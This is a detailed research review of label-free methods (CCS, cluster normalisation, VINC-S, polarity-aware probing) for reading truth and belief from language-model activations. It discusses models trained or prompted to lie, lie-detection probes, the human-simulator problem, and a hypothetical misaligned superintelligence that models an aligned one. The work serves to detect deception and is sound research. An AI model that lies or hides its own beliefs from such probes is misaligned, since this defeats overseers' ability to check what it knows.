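In the simplified model of the film reviews, Δ is 2*s***t** + 2*d***w**, where *s* is the sentiment and *d* the planted word. The word's share of the variation is |**w**|²/(|**t**|² + |**w**|²). If **w** is twice as long as **t**, the word accounts for 80% and the sentiment for 20%. Calculating these shares requires knowing which word ended each review, but it doesn't require a probe.

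Under this definition, the claim that PCA finds the most prominent feature is close to true by construction, because PCA finds the direction of greatest variance. The experiments show which feature lies along that direction. For CCS the claim is an empirical prediction, and it is only roughly correct. When the team added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic-classification task on Chinchilla, the correct choice lay along the first principal component and the random word along the second. PCA and k-means did well on the topics. CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word, which was the less prominent feature. Schouten and Bloem's results at the full stop support the same conclusion, because CCS found truth there while PCA found a direction with higher variance.

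Premise 2 should therefore say that CCS tends to return one of the prominent features. This correction doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on CCS, because it means the result also depends on the random start. In some cases, a user who runs CCS many times can see that the runs disagree, even without knowing any correct answers. But Chinchilla's probes all followed Alice's stated opinion instead of the truth, and a user without labels would have found their agreement reassuring.

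Variance is an imperfect measure of prominence because it depends on how researchers prepare the data. Farquhar and colleagues subtract the average from each coordinate of the activations, then divide by the coordinate's standard deviation. The division stretches some directions and shrinks others, so it can change which feature varies most. A feature's prominence therefore depends on the model, the dataset and the preprocessing.

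Repeating Alice's opinion avoids the circularity more directly. The team could decide how often she stated it before training any probe, and the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL moved towards her opinion as the number went up, so the number of repetitions could be used to predict what the search would find. The experiment would be stronger if the team had also measured how the variance changed with each repetition, which would have connected the two notions of prominence.

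What a model needs to compute might also help predict which features are prominent. A commenter on Marks's post expects basic features to be more salient than derived ones. Truth in a contrast pair is formally an exclusive-or of the answer word and the right answer, but the commenter suggests that it may still count as basic if it is very useful to the model. By the same reasoning, an opinion should compete with truth more strongly than a random word does, because a model needs the opinion to predict what its holder will say next. Chinchilla fits this pattern, since its CCS runs were divided over "Banana" but not over Alice's stated opinion. Mistral-7B fits it less well, because the random word alone was enough to make its CCS probes detect that word instead of truth.

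## A model's own knowledge and the beliefs it can simulate

A probe that tracks somebody's beliefs, unlike one that detects "Banana", will pass almost any test that people can grade, because most people are right about most ordinary matters. According to Premise 4, adding more consistency conditions can't solve this problem, because the beliefs a model simulates are also consistent.

### Four things a probe might track

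A hypothetical language model, trained on the maintenance records of thousands of bridges, predicts what future records will contain. One bridge has a cable that will fail in 2031, but the model calculates that it will fail in 2037. Engineers who have inspected the bridge would say 2050, and a salesman quoted in the prompt believes the cable will last forever.

A truth-like feature could track any of these four answers.

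| Statement | What is true | What the model relies on | What people would say | What the salesman believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel can rust | True | True | True | True |
| The cable will fail before 2035 | True | False | False | False |
| The cable will fail before 2040 | True | True | False | False |
| The cable will fail before 2060 | True | True | True | False |

Each column gives a statement and its negation opposite values, so a probe that reproduced any one column would have a perfect CCS loss. All four columns agree about rust, and researchers can label only statements of roughly that kind as true or false.

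Experiments on CCS score probes against the correct answers rather than against what the model relies on. Huben objected to this in 2022 because accuracy measures latent knowledge only if the model knows every correct answer.

A probe that gives the model's answers is a direct reporter (the "direct translator" of the *Eliciting latent knowledge* report), and a probe that gives the engineers' answers is a human simulator. Dropping human labels removes the reward for copying people's mistakes, but it doesn't penalise the human simulator, because both probes satisfy negation-consistency. If the bridge's owner asked whether the cable would fail before 2040, a human simulator would answer "no", and the bridge would stay open.

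### Why further conditions may not help

A model can better predict what different people write if it represents what they believe, and each person's beliefs are mostly consistent with each other. Farquhar and colleagues think a capable model could represent an extremely large number of such sets of beliefs, because networks can use superposition, which means storing many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

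The simulated believers need not be human or badly informed. A superintelligent agent would have to model other superintelligent agents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a misaligned superintelligence, whose goals conflict with people's, would probably model an aligned one very well. It might also represent a near-copy of itself that is wrong about the point in question. They admit this might sound perverse, but working out what would follow if one were wrong is an ordinary part of reasoning.

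Probability theory makes the near-copy precise. Let Pr be the model's own probabilities, and let *E* be some claim that it considers possible but doubtful. A simulated twin that takes *E* for granted has the probabilities Pr(*A* | *E*), the probability of *A* given *E*. For every claim *A*:

$$\Pr(A \mid E) + \Pr(\text{not } A \mid E) = 1$$

Suppose the model gives the cable a 0.8 probability of failing before 2040. It gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the inspection missed nothing, and given that claim, its probability of failure drops to 0.05. The model's probabilities for failure and no failure are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the twin's are 0.05 and 0.95, so both pairs add up to one. The twin also obeys every other rule of probability, such as the rule that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies.

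A condition built only from logic and probability therefore cannot separate a model's beliefs from those of such a twin, which makes premise 4 hard to dispute as a claim about what consistency can guarantee. Whether models contain many such sets of beliefs, in a form that a probe can read, is a separate, empirical question. Real people are also less consistent than the twin. A conspiracy theorist may accept two incompatible accounts of the same event, and a search that linked many statements would penalise a faithful simulation of that person. The DeepMind team's attempt to find the beliefs of a political group produced only inconsistent probes.

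### Burns's short list

Burns anticipated much of this in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*. He wrote that confusion between a model's beliefs and human ones is likely to be a problem by default, but he thought researchers could solve it if four hypotheses held.

The first is that a model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. It would often help a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it. It would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt asked about him.

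Second, a search like CCS could find all of these features. Researchers would find one, then look for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Third, one of them would be what the model itself takes to be true. Suppose a prompt lists very hard questions, each with its correct answer. Burns expected a good enough predictor to continue with correct answers to similar questions, provided it knew them. To do that, it would have to recognise that the earlier answers were true, so representing truth would help it predict. He worried that a model's knowledge might never connect to language. MuZero, for example, is a game-playing program with superhuman concepts that nobody can ask it about in words. But he thought suitable prompting or training would probably fix this.

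The last hypothesis is that researchers could pick out the right candidate without labels. Burns imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. One way to get a bit, which he credits to Beth Barnes, is to use questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these, a feature for what people would say should be close to 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident. Burns also sketched a test for a model that simulates a deceptive AI system. If the simulation has to keep track of its own lies, its representations should predict where it lies better than the honest candidate's do.

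Huben doubted the first hypothesis. He expected hundreds of truth-like features instead of a handful, one for each of many political and cultural outlooks, because language models are good at role-play. Burns's ten bits would still be enough to pick out one feature among hundreds. Obtaining those bits is the harder problem, because an ordinary test question supplies one only if the candidate features give different answers and somebody already knows which answer the model relies on.

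Huben also pointed out that CCS was wrong about 29% of the time. If two probes track the same feature but each makes independent errors on 29% of the questions, they disagree on 2 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 41%, of them. At that error rate, disagreement is poor evidence that two probes track different beliefs. Better probes would reduce this problem. Huben allowed that a model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the beliefs it simulates, and he wanted to see an experiment on that.

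Farquhar and colleagues add that some features may appear only under particular prompts. Burns accepts this in his remark about Bill Gates and sees it as an advantage, because it keeps the list of features short. But then the list depends on the prompt, and the model's own knowledge may not always be on it.

The two tests for choosing among the candidates also have gaps. People often give confident answers to questions they can't settle, as the engineers do about the cable, and in those cases Barnes's test has no uncertainty to detect. It also fails when the simulated believer knows as much as the model. The test for lies works only on a simulated liar, so it misses a twin that is merely mistaken. Burns expected some of his hypotheses to turn out wrong.

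### Whether there is anything to find

This dispute assumes that a model has knowledge of its own, separate from that of the people it simulates. A commenter on the DeepMind post denied this for base models such as Chinchilla, which are trained only to predict text. In the commenter's view, a base model consists entirely of simulations of people, so a direct reporter would have nothing to report. The nearest thing to latent knowledge would be the average opinion of everyone who has written on the subject. The commenter guessed that a model computes this average around the middle layers and then adjusts it to fit whoever is speaking. Training a model to act as a consistent assistant might produce something more like a belief of its own.

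Burns's guess about the models of 2022 was not far from this position.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, dispute a broader version of the claim, that a system which only predicts the next word can't have any beliefs. They argue that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether it does is an empirical question. Their argument is compatible with the commenter's view, since a model could track what different people believe without having any further belief of its own.

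Later work gives some support for attributing beliefs to more capable models. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checked whether it predicted the model's answers to new prompts. It did for highly capable models, and predictability broadly rose with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, similarly found that larger models more often gave consistent answers when researchers asked for the same belief in different ways. Both results concern only outputs, and a model that always played the same well-informed character would produce similar ones, so they don't settle whether the beliefs are the model's or the character's.

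### A probe that found the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS on simpler material than Burns and colleagues had used. They paired short statements about science and companies, such as "The earth orbits the sun", with their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model that Meta released in 2023.

The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The reason is visible in the average outputs.

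| Layer, counted from the end | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the plain statements are true, so a probe for truth should average about 0.5 on both plain and negated statements. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to tell the two apart. In the third, they had learned some other feature unrelated to truth.

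Normalisation should have prevented this, but Levinstein and Herrmann say that accuracy stayed low even when they normalised the activations as Burns and colleagues had. However, the figures in the table come from a neural network with 100 hidden units, not a linear probe. Normalisation makes it harder for a linear probe to separate the two kinds of statement, but a network with a hidden layer doesn't have that limitation. The figures are therefore clearer evidence against the CCS loss than against linear CCS, although Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with a variety of methods, so the choice of probe may not explain the failure.

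A detector for "not" isn't a simulated belief, so the experiment bears mostly on the first three premises. It also prompted attempts to fix the problem, including *Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper on lie detection. The paper addresses Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes trained on labelled affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and reports a classifier that is 94% accurate on simple statements.

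Their conceptual argument reaches further. Let *C* mean that a statement *x* is commonly believed. For any probabilities:

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } C) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } C) = 1$$

The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't add up to one, just as the probabilities of truth and falsehood do. Levinstein and Herrmann infer that coherence can't isolate truth, even if one checks all the rules of probability.

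The conclusion holds, but the example of a probe for "true and commonly believed" needs more care. A correct statement of a rare metal's melting point is true but not commonly believed, and its negation is false, so the probe outputs 0 for both and its consistency loss is 1, the maximum. To avoid this loss, the probe would have to treat the negated statement differently, as the specially constructed probe in Theorem 1 does. The problem doesn't arise on a training set of well-known facts, however. A probe for the other example, "believed by most people", avoids the loss without treating negations differently wherever most people hold an opinion.

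They also warn against reading a CCS probe's outputs as the model's degrees of belief. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for the two halves of a pair can reduce its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however unsure the model is. This is another problem for Barnes's test, which depends on seeing where a candidate is uncertain.

### What would count as a belief

If coherence isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, Levinstein and Herrmann's first suggestion is to also require that the model use what the probe finds. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own predictions. A probe's output could likewise be accurate without playing any part in how the model works.

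Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned this into four requirements. Each comes in degrees.

Accuracy means the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well, and a representation that is usually wrong couldn't explain that.

Coherence covers more than negation. The same method of reading should work for "Paris is in France", "Proust was a French author" and the two joined by "and", and it should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures besides belief to meet even this broader requirement, including truth in some other possible world. The twin that takes *E* for granted is one such case.

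Uniformity requires the representation to work the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities can also read beliefs about numbers. They acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction for truth seems to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. They treat it as a practical requirement because better tools for reading a network could make a scattered representation usable.

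The last requirement is that the model must use the representation to decide what to write. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations. Suppose the prompt asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation.

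Herrmann and Levinstein's standards were written to identify beliefs in general, and are less good at establishing whose beliefs a probe has found. Accuracy rules out an ignorant character, but a simulated expert's beliefs can be accurate, coherent and uniform. Use looks the most promising standard, but a model also uses a character's beliefs when it predicts what that character says next. How widely the model uses a belief could distinguish its own knowledge from a character's. The salesman's opinion of the cable should matter only when he is involved, while the model's own estimate should affect its predictions whoever is speaking. This can be tested by changing the context and checking whether the representation persists.

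### How context moves the truth direction

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave a model a hypothesis such as "In New York, days are shortest in December", sometimes after a premise such as "December is during the winter for New York", which the text described as either correct or incorrect. They measured how the premise changed a probe's output for the hypothesis. They tested Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b, one of them instruction-tuned.

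A probe might be reading any of three kinds of belief. A prior belief ignores the premise. A conditional belief assumes the text is true, so a supporting premise raises the probability of the hypothesis and a denial of that premise doesn't. A marginal belief depends on the model's own view of the premise, whether the text affirms or denies it. A detector meant to catch false statements would need something like a prior or marginal belief, because a conditional belief accepts the text even when it is false.

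At every layer of Llama2-7b where a probe did better than chance, the premises affected its predictions. This was true even of probes trained on hypotheses alone, which suggests that the model has no fully separate representation of what it would believe without the context.

Irrelevant text also moved the probes. The main label-free method was contrast-consistent reflection, a more stable variant of CCS that requires the two halves of a pair to be mirror images. After it was trained on hypotheses with premises, its output for a hypothesis that followed from the premise rose from 0.50 to 0.86 when the premise was present. An unrelated premise changed the output by about two-thirds as much as a relevant one, and a premise of random letters by more than half as much. Probes trained without premises did even worse, since irrelevant text affected them about as much as relevant text. That comparison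 is less informative for the label-free probe, because relevant premises hardly moved it.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that beliefs attributed to models using current truth probes do not faithfully describe what the models do. They grant that the models could be at fault as well as the probes, although several kinds of probe had the same problem.

One of their experiments is more encouraging. In Llama2-13b, they moved a premise's activations from true towards false along the direction that a probe had found. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that it contradicted became more probable. The direction from contrast-consistent reflection had a larger effect than the one from logistic regression. So a label-free search had found a direction that the model uses to draw inferences, which partly satisfies the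 requirement of use. But the model uses it to work out what follows from the text, and it needs to do that whether it is simulating a character or making its own judgment.

### Models trained to err for Bob

The best evidence against premise 4 comes from models that researchers trained to give two different answers to the same question. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained each of eight models separately on 12 sets of yes-no questions. The models had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and included Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

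Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In the hardest version, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only when the questions are easy and the model is behaving well.

They report the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

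$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Their AUROCs on the hard questions averaged 0.53 and 0.87, so a probe that recovers half the gap has an AUROC of 0.70. The table gives the average share of the gap recovered.

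| Method | All of Alice's questions → Bob's | Alice's easy questions → Bob's hard ones | Everything → Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The probes often gave the correct answer while the model gave Bob's wrong one. This was clearest in the middle layers; in later layers, some probes followed the output instead. Mallen and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training probes to reproduce Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and these probes didn't simply follow the output when Alice was speaking. These results suggest that some knowledge persists whoever is in the prompt. They also fit the commenter's guess that the model forms a shared estimate in the middle layers and later adjusts it to the speaker.

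Label-free methods had mixed results. CCS and contrast-pair PCA rarely switched to following the speaker. Their performance on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of their performance on Bob's hard ones, more so than for labelled probes. This bias is useful, and Mallen and colleagues would like to build it into a labelled method.

But both methods did much worse when trained on all the data, as one would normally train a method that needs no labels. CCS recovered only 15% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.58, possibly because the answer the current speaker would give is just as consistent as the correct answer, and the two differ once Bob's prompts are added to the training data. The better results depended on knowing in advance which prompts were trustworthy and which questions were easy. On Mistral 7B, mixing many prompt templates also reduced CCS from 67% to about zero and contrast-pair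 PCA from 59% to 6%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

### Why trained errors are an imperfect test

In these experiments Alice is always right, so the correct answer, the model's knowledge and Alice's opinion are the same on every question the model has mastered. A probe that tracked what Alice would say would therefore get the same score as a direct reporter. Mallen and colleagues define context-independent knowledge in a way that allows for this, with each character's knowledge present and readable in every context. That would help anyone who wants correct answers and can identify the truthful character. It is also very close to premise 4.

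Some of Bob's mistakes may also keep the truth in the activations only because of how the mistakes are constructed. The most natural way for the model to add one to the first digit of a sum is to work out the correct sum first. This applies to all five arithmetic datasets. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Bob's rules for hemispheres and for film or product sentiment don't require the right answer, and logistic regression on contrast pairs still recovered 92% of the gap on both. CCS recovered 93% on sentiment but only 52% on hemispheres.

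How the models acquired their errors also matters. Mallen and colleagues mostly used a light form of training that makes limited changes to a model that already knew many of the answers. They also rewarded correct answers for Alice throughout, so half of the training still required that knowledge and the model was unlikely to lose it. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the share recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 76% to 69%, though that of CCS rose from 53% to 58%. They acknowledge that they didn't test models that always use some mechanism other than truth and depart from the truth only where nobody can check, which is how a human simulator works.

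A model trained to give false answers may also no longer believe the true ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that existing test models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both successes and failures of detection hard to interpret. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to fix this with 13 models whose hidden beliefs could be verified in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. When models were prompted to lie, two probes and a method based on output probabilities had worked better on more capable models. All three did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that show up there.

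Role-play requires no special training. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and people reviewed all 8,916 responses. The researchers tested whether eight existing lie-detection probes would flag the falsehoods or match the character's beliefs. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same character's prompt. That comparison is the fairest because a probe can't succeed by detecting that the prompt describes a conspiracy theorist.

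## Repairs to label-free probing

A defender of label-free probing can accept most of this evidence and reply that it concerns first attempts. Since 2023, researchers have changed the normalisation, added conditions to the search and compared a model's activations under different instructions. A repair would weaken premise 3 if it stopped the search from returning a distractor such as "Banana", and would weaken premise 4 if it separated a model's own knowledge from the beliefs it simulates.

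### Normalising within groups

Ordinary normalisation removes the answer word but leaves its combinations with other features, and the distractor survives in one of those combinations. Rohin Shah had pointed out that removing only that one would require knowing which it was. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Walter Laurito, Sharan Maiya and colleagues try to find out from the activations, without labels. Their method has five steps:

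1. Record the activations for both halves of every contrast pair, as in CCS.
2. Average the two halves of each pair.
3. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages, which puts pairs with similar averages into the same group. The team used HDBSCAN, which works out the number of groups itself.
4. Normalise each group separately. From every "Yes" text, subtract the average of the "Yes" texts in its group, then divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" texts.
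5. Train CCS or contrast-pair PCA on the result.

The simplified model of the film reviews shows why this can work. The answer word has opposite signs in the two halves of a pair, so every term that depends on it cancels in the average. A constant remains, along with the sentiment *s* and the planted word *d*, each in its own direction:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi(x^{+}) + \phi(x^{-})\right] = \mathbf{c} + s\,\mathbf{v} + d\,\mathbf{m}$$

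If **m** is long, the averages form one group for "Banana" and one for "Shed". Within the "Banana" group, *d* is always +1, so *d***w**, the term that combines the planted word with the answer word, is the same for every pair and the subtraction removes it. The difference between the two halves is then 2*s***t**, which depends on the sentiment but not on the planted word.

The average also contains *s***v**, the sentiment of the review. If **v** is longer than **m**, the clustering algorithm may group the reviews by sentiment. The subtraction then removes *s***t** and leaves only the distractor, 2*d***w**. The team chose to cluster averages because one half of each pair is true and the other is false, so truth cancels out. But the right answer itself doesn't cancel if the model has already inferred it from the review. The paper lists the assumption that the averages contain no information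 about knowledge as a possible limitation, and says it seems to hold in practice.

The main tests used Mistral-7B, with activations from layer 24 of 32 and 50 probes per setting. The team applied ordinary normalisation to the held-out texts, because a useful probe should also work on texts that belong to none of the groups found in training. This left the distractor in the test activations, so a probe that relied on it could not score well. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

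| Prompt | CCS: ordinary → by group | Contrast-pair PCA: ordinary → by group | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a random word | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's stated opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |
| Common misconceptions, plain question | 66 → 65 | 66 → 66 | 81 |
| Common misconceptions, literal instructions | 73 → 74 | 79 → 79 | 81 |
| Common misconceptions, Professor Smith | 76 → 76 | 79 → 79 | 81 |

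With random words, grouping closes 59% of the gap to the labelled probe for CCS and 70% for PCA. It also usually helped in five other models, each tested at four depths. This is a real improvement on the failure that other researchers have reproduced most reliably, but 77–81% accuracy is still poor for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

The result for Alice's opinion is harder to interpret. On Mistral-7B, CCS gained 21 points and PCA gained one. The team attributes the CCS gain to removing the opinion as a distractor, but with ordinary normalisation only a few of the probes had learned Alice's opinion. Most had not, and were still near chance on the sentiment, so something else must account for much of the gain. On the other models, the gains were smaller than with random words, and on Phi-2 grouping made the probes worse.

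Grouping made no difference on the questions about common misconceptions. The team says that these prompts contain no distractor to remove and that the model's knowledge itself differs in quality between prompts. The labelled probe's results cast some doubt on this explanation, because it scored 81% with all three prompts, so the correct answers were equally readable in each case. Only the label-free methods did worse with the plain prompt. Some property of that prompt kept them from finding the answers, and clustering the averages did not fix this.

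### Why grouping leaves simulated beliefs in place

The team states that the method does not distinguish knowledge from simulated knowledge. This follows from the algebra. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, the difference between the two halves of a pair was 2*s***t** + 2*sc***w**, where *s* marks which choice is correct and *c* whether the passage is about a company. Even if the clustering works perfectly and puts the companies in their own group, "Choice 1" is still correct for half of the passages in that group. Both *s***t** and *sc***w** therefore average to zero, so subtracting the group's average removes neither, and Alice's answers stay in the activations.

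A simulated belief varies with the question in much the same way as the truth does, unlike "banana," which has nothing to do with the right answer and so is constant within its group. The team's own derivation gives the same result because it keeps every combination of a distractor with truth.

The team could not test this case, because ordinary CCS didn't fail on it. But the attempt produced a more encouraging result without any repair. When the prompt described Alice's dislike of the word "company", Mistral-7B's own accuracy on company passages fell from 96% to 39%, because the model was predicting what she would say. Contrast-pair PCA, a label-free probe, still classified every company passage correctly.

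The team suspects that the original failure appeared in Chinchilla because that model is ten times as large and represents Alice's opinion more clearly. If so, the encouraging result would not last as models improve. Testing this would require comparing several sizes of the same model, but the team compared only small models from different families.

### Requiring the same answer to every paraphrase

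The VINC-S method incorporates the idea that somebody who believes a statement should still believe it when it is reworded. For example, somebody who believes that cats are mammals should also believe that a cat is a kind of mammal. The method is named after its four ingredients: variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. A team including Nora Belrose at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, began the work in spring 2023 as a follow-up to CCS and published the results in 2024.

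The method starts with several phrasings of each statement and of its negation. For a direction **w** in the activations, every text has a score. Let *s̄*⁺ be a statement's average score over its phrasings and *s̄*⁻ the average for its negation. VINC-S looks for the direction of length one that maximises:

$$J = \alpha\left[\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}^{+}) + \operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}^{-})\right] - 2\gamma\operatorname{Cov}(\bar{s}^{+},\bar{s}^{-}) - \beta V + \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{T} - \bar{s}_{F})^{2}$$

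The weights α, γ, β and σ are zero or positive, and the researcher chooses them.

- The α term rewards scores that vary a lot from one statement to the next.
- The γ term rewards directions along which a statement scores high when its negation scores low, which is the loose form of negation-consistency already present in PCA.
- The β term penalises *V*, the average variance among the phrasings of one statement.
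- The σ term is optional and needs labels. It rewards (up to a constant factor) a large distance between the average true example and the average false one.

For example, suppose a statement has three phrasings. One direction scores them 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and another scores them 3, 1 and −1. Both average 1, but the variance among the phrasings is about 0.007 for the first direction and 2.7 for the second. The β term penalizes the second direction because its scores vary with the wording.

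Several methods are special cases of VINC-S. When α and γ are equal and the other weights are zero, VINC-S is contrast-pair PCA applied to the averages. When only γ is nonzero, it uses the same criterion as the eigenproblem that Schouten and Bloem later proposed. Like that eigenproblem, VINC-S has an exact solution, the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue, so the result doesn't depend on a random start.

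EleutherAI tested it on the models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to err when "Bob" appears in the prompt. The probes learned from Alice's easy questions and then faced Bob's hard ones. With one style of prompt, and averaging over all layers, the AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best settings of VINC-S | 0.648 |
| Difference between the average true and the average false example (labelled) | 0.630 |
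| Contrast-pair PCA | 0.611 |

The gains are small, and the group picked the best settings after seeing the results of many combinations. The group calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". At the layer researchers would normally choose, almost all settings that rewarded variance worked equally well. The method may have done worse because the test used activations at the answer token, whereas the models had learned their errors with prompts that stopped before the answer.

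The weights are more informative than the scores. EleutherAI had suspected that the variance term would be useless because it has no principled connection with truth, but it turned out to be the important one. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly if at all. Rewarding negation-consistency made the probes *worse* on average across all layers, and all the best settings left it out. This agrees with Schouten and Bloem's finding that CCS's performance comes mostly from the confidence loss, and it is discouraging for attempts to repair the method by adding principles.

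Invariance should help against some distractors. If "Banana" and "Shed" are assigned separately to each phrasing, a direction that tracks the word gives the phrasings different scores, and the β term penalises it. But if all phrasings of a review end in the same word, or all quote the same opinion from Alice, the distractor is as invariant as the truth. Simulated beliefs are also invariant, since a simulated salesman who thinks the cable will last forever thinks so however the question is worded.

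Like CCS, VINC-S doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", and EleutherAI used labelled examples to decide. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package that contains both methods, adds an adjustable scaling of the CCS outputs to deal with this ambiguity, but scaling alone can't determine which end is which. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which extracts a similar direction from small models, describes such a method as label-free except for one sign bit, given pairs that somebody has constructed so that the two statements differ in truth value.

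### Checking a statement against its opposite

CCS compares "Yes" and "No" after a single question but doesn't compare different questions. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) adds a comparison between a harmful statement and a harmless alternative, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which makes four texts.

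The training of the probe stays as it was in CCS. What is new is a pair of measures computed from its four outputs. Write *S* for the safe statement, *H* for the harmful one, and Y and N for the two answers. Polar consistency is:

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{S}^{Y} - p_{H}^{N})^{2} + (p_{S}^{N} - p_{H}^{Y})^{2}\right]\cdot\operatorname{sign}(p_{S}^{Y} - p_{H}^{Y})\cdot\operatorname{sign}(p_{H}^{N} - p_{S}^{N})$$

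Agreeing with one statement should go with rejecting the other, so both squares should be close to zero. The signs make the result negative when the probe prefers the safe statement under one answer and the harmful statement under the other. The contradiction index is:

$$\text{CI} = p_{S}^{Y}\,p_{H}^{Y} + p_{S}^{N}\,p_{H}^{N}$$

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows of the table come from the paper, and the last two apply the formulas to simple cases.

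| What the probe does | Safe: Yes, No | Harmful: Yes, No | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.84, 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Outputs 0.5 for everything | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Follows a last word shared by all four texts | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0 | 0.85 |

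The last row shows how such a check could expose a distractor. A probe that follows "Banana" gives a statement and its opposite the same outputs, which produces a very high contradiction index. Polar consistency does not detect this, because both signs are zero. Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on any single measure and use accuracy as a third, which requires knowing which statements are safe.

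The tests covered 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. Nine were small models from the BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 families and their relatives, some trained further on hate speech or detoxification. The other seven were Llama 3 8B with and without instruction tuning, the related safety filter Llama Guard 2, and the 2B and 9B sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without instruction tuning. In the seven larger models, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in the small models.

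The design is most useful in how it handles the word "not", which had fooled Levinstein and Herrmann's probes. In one dataset of 625 pairs, "not" appears in about 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a detector for that word would score only about 53%. A control version replaces every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The results show that the probes were responding to what the negation means. For the larger models, the replacement changed polar consistency by 0.27 on average and the contradiction index by 0.32, while switching between two kinds of genuine pair changed them by 0.03 and 0.07.

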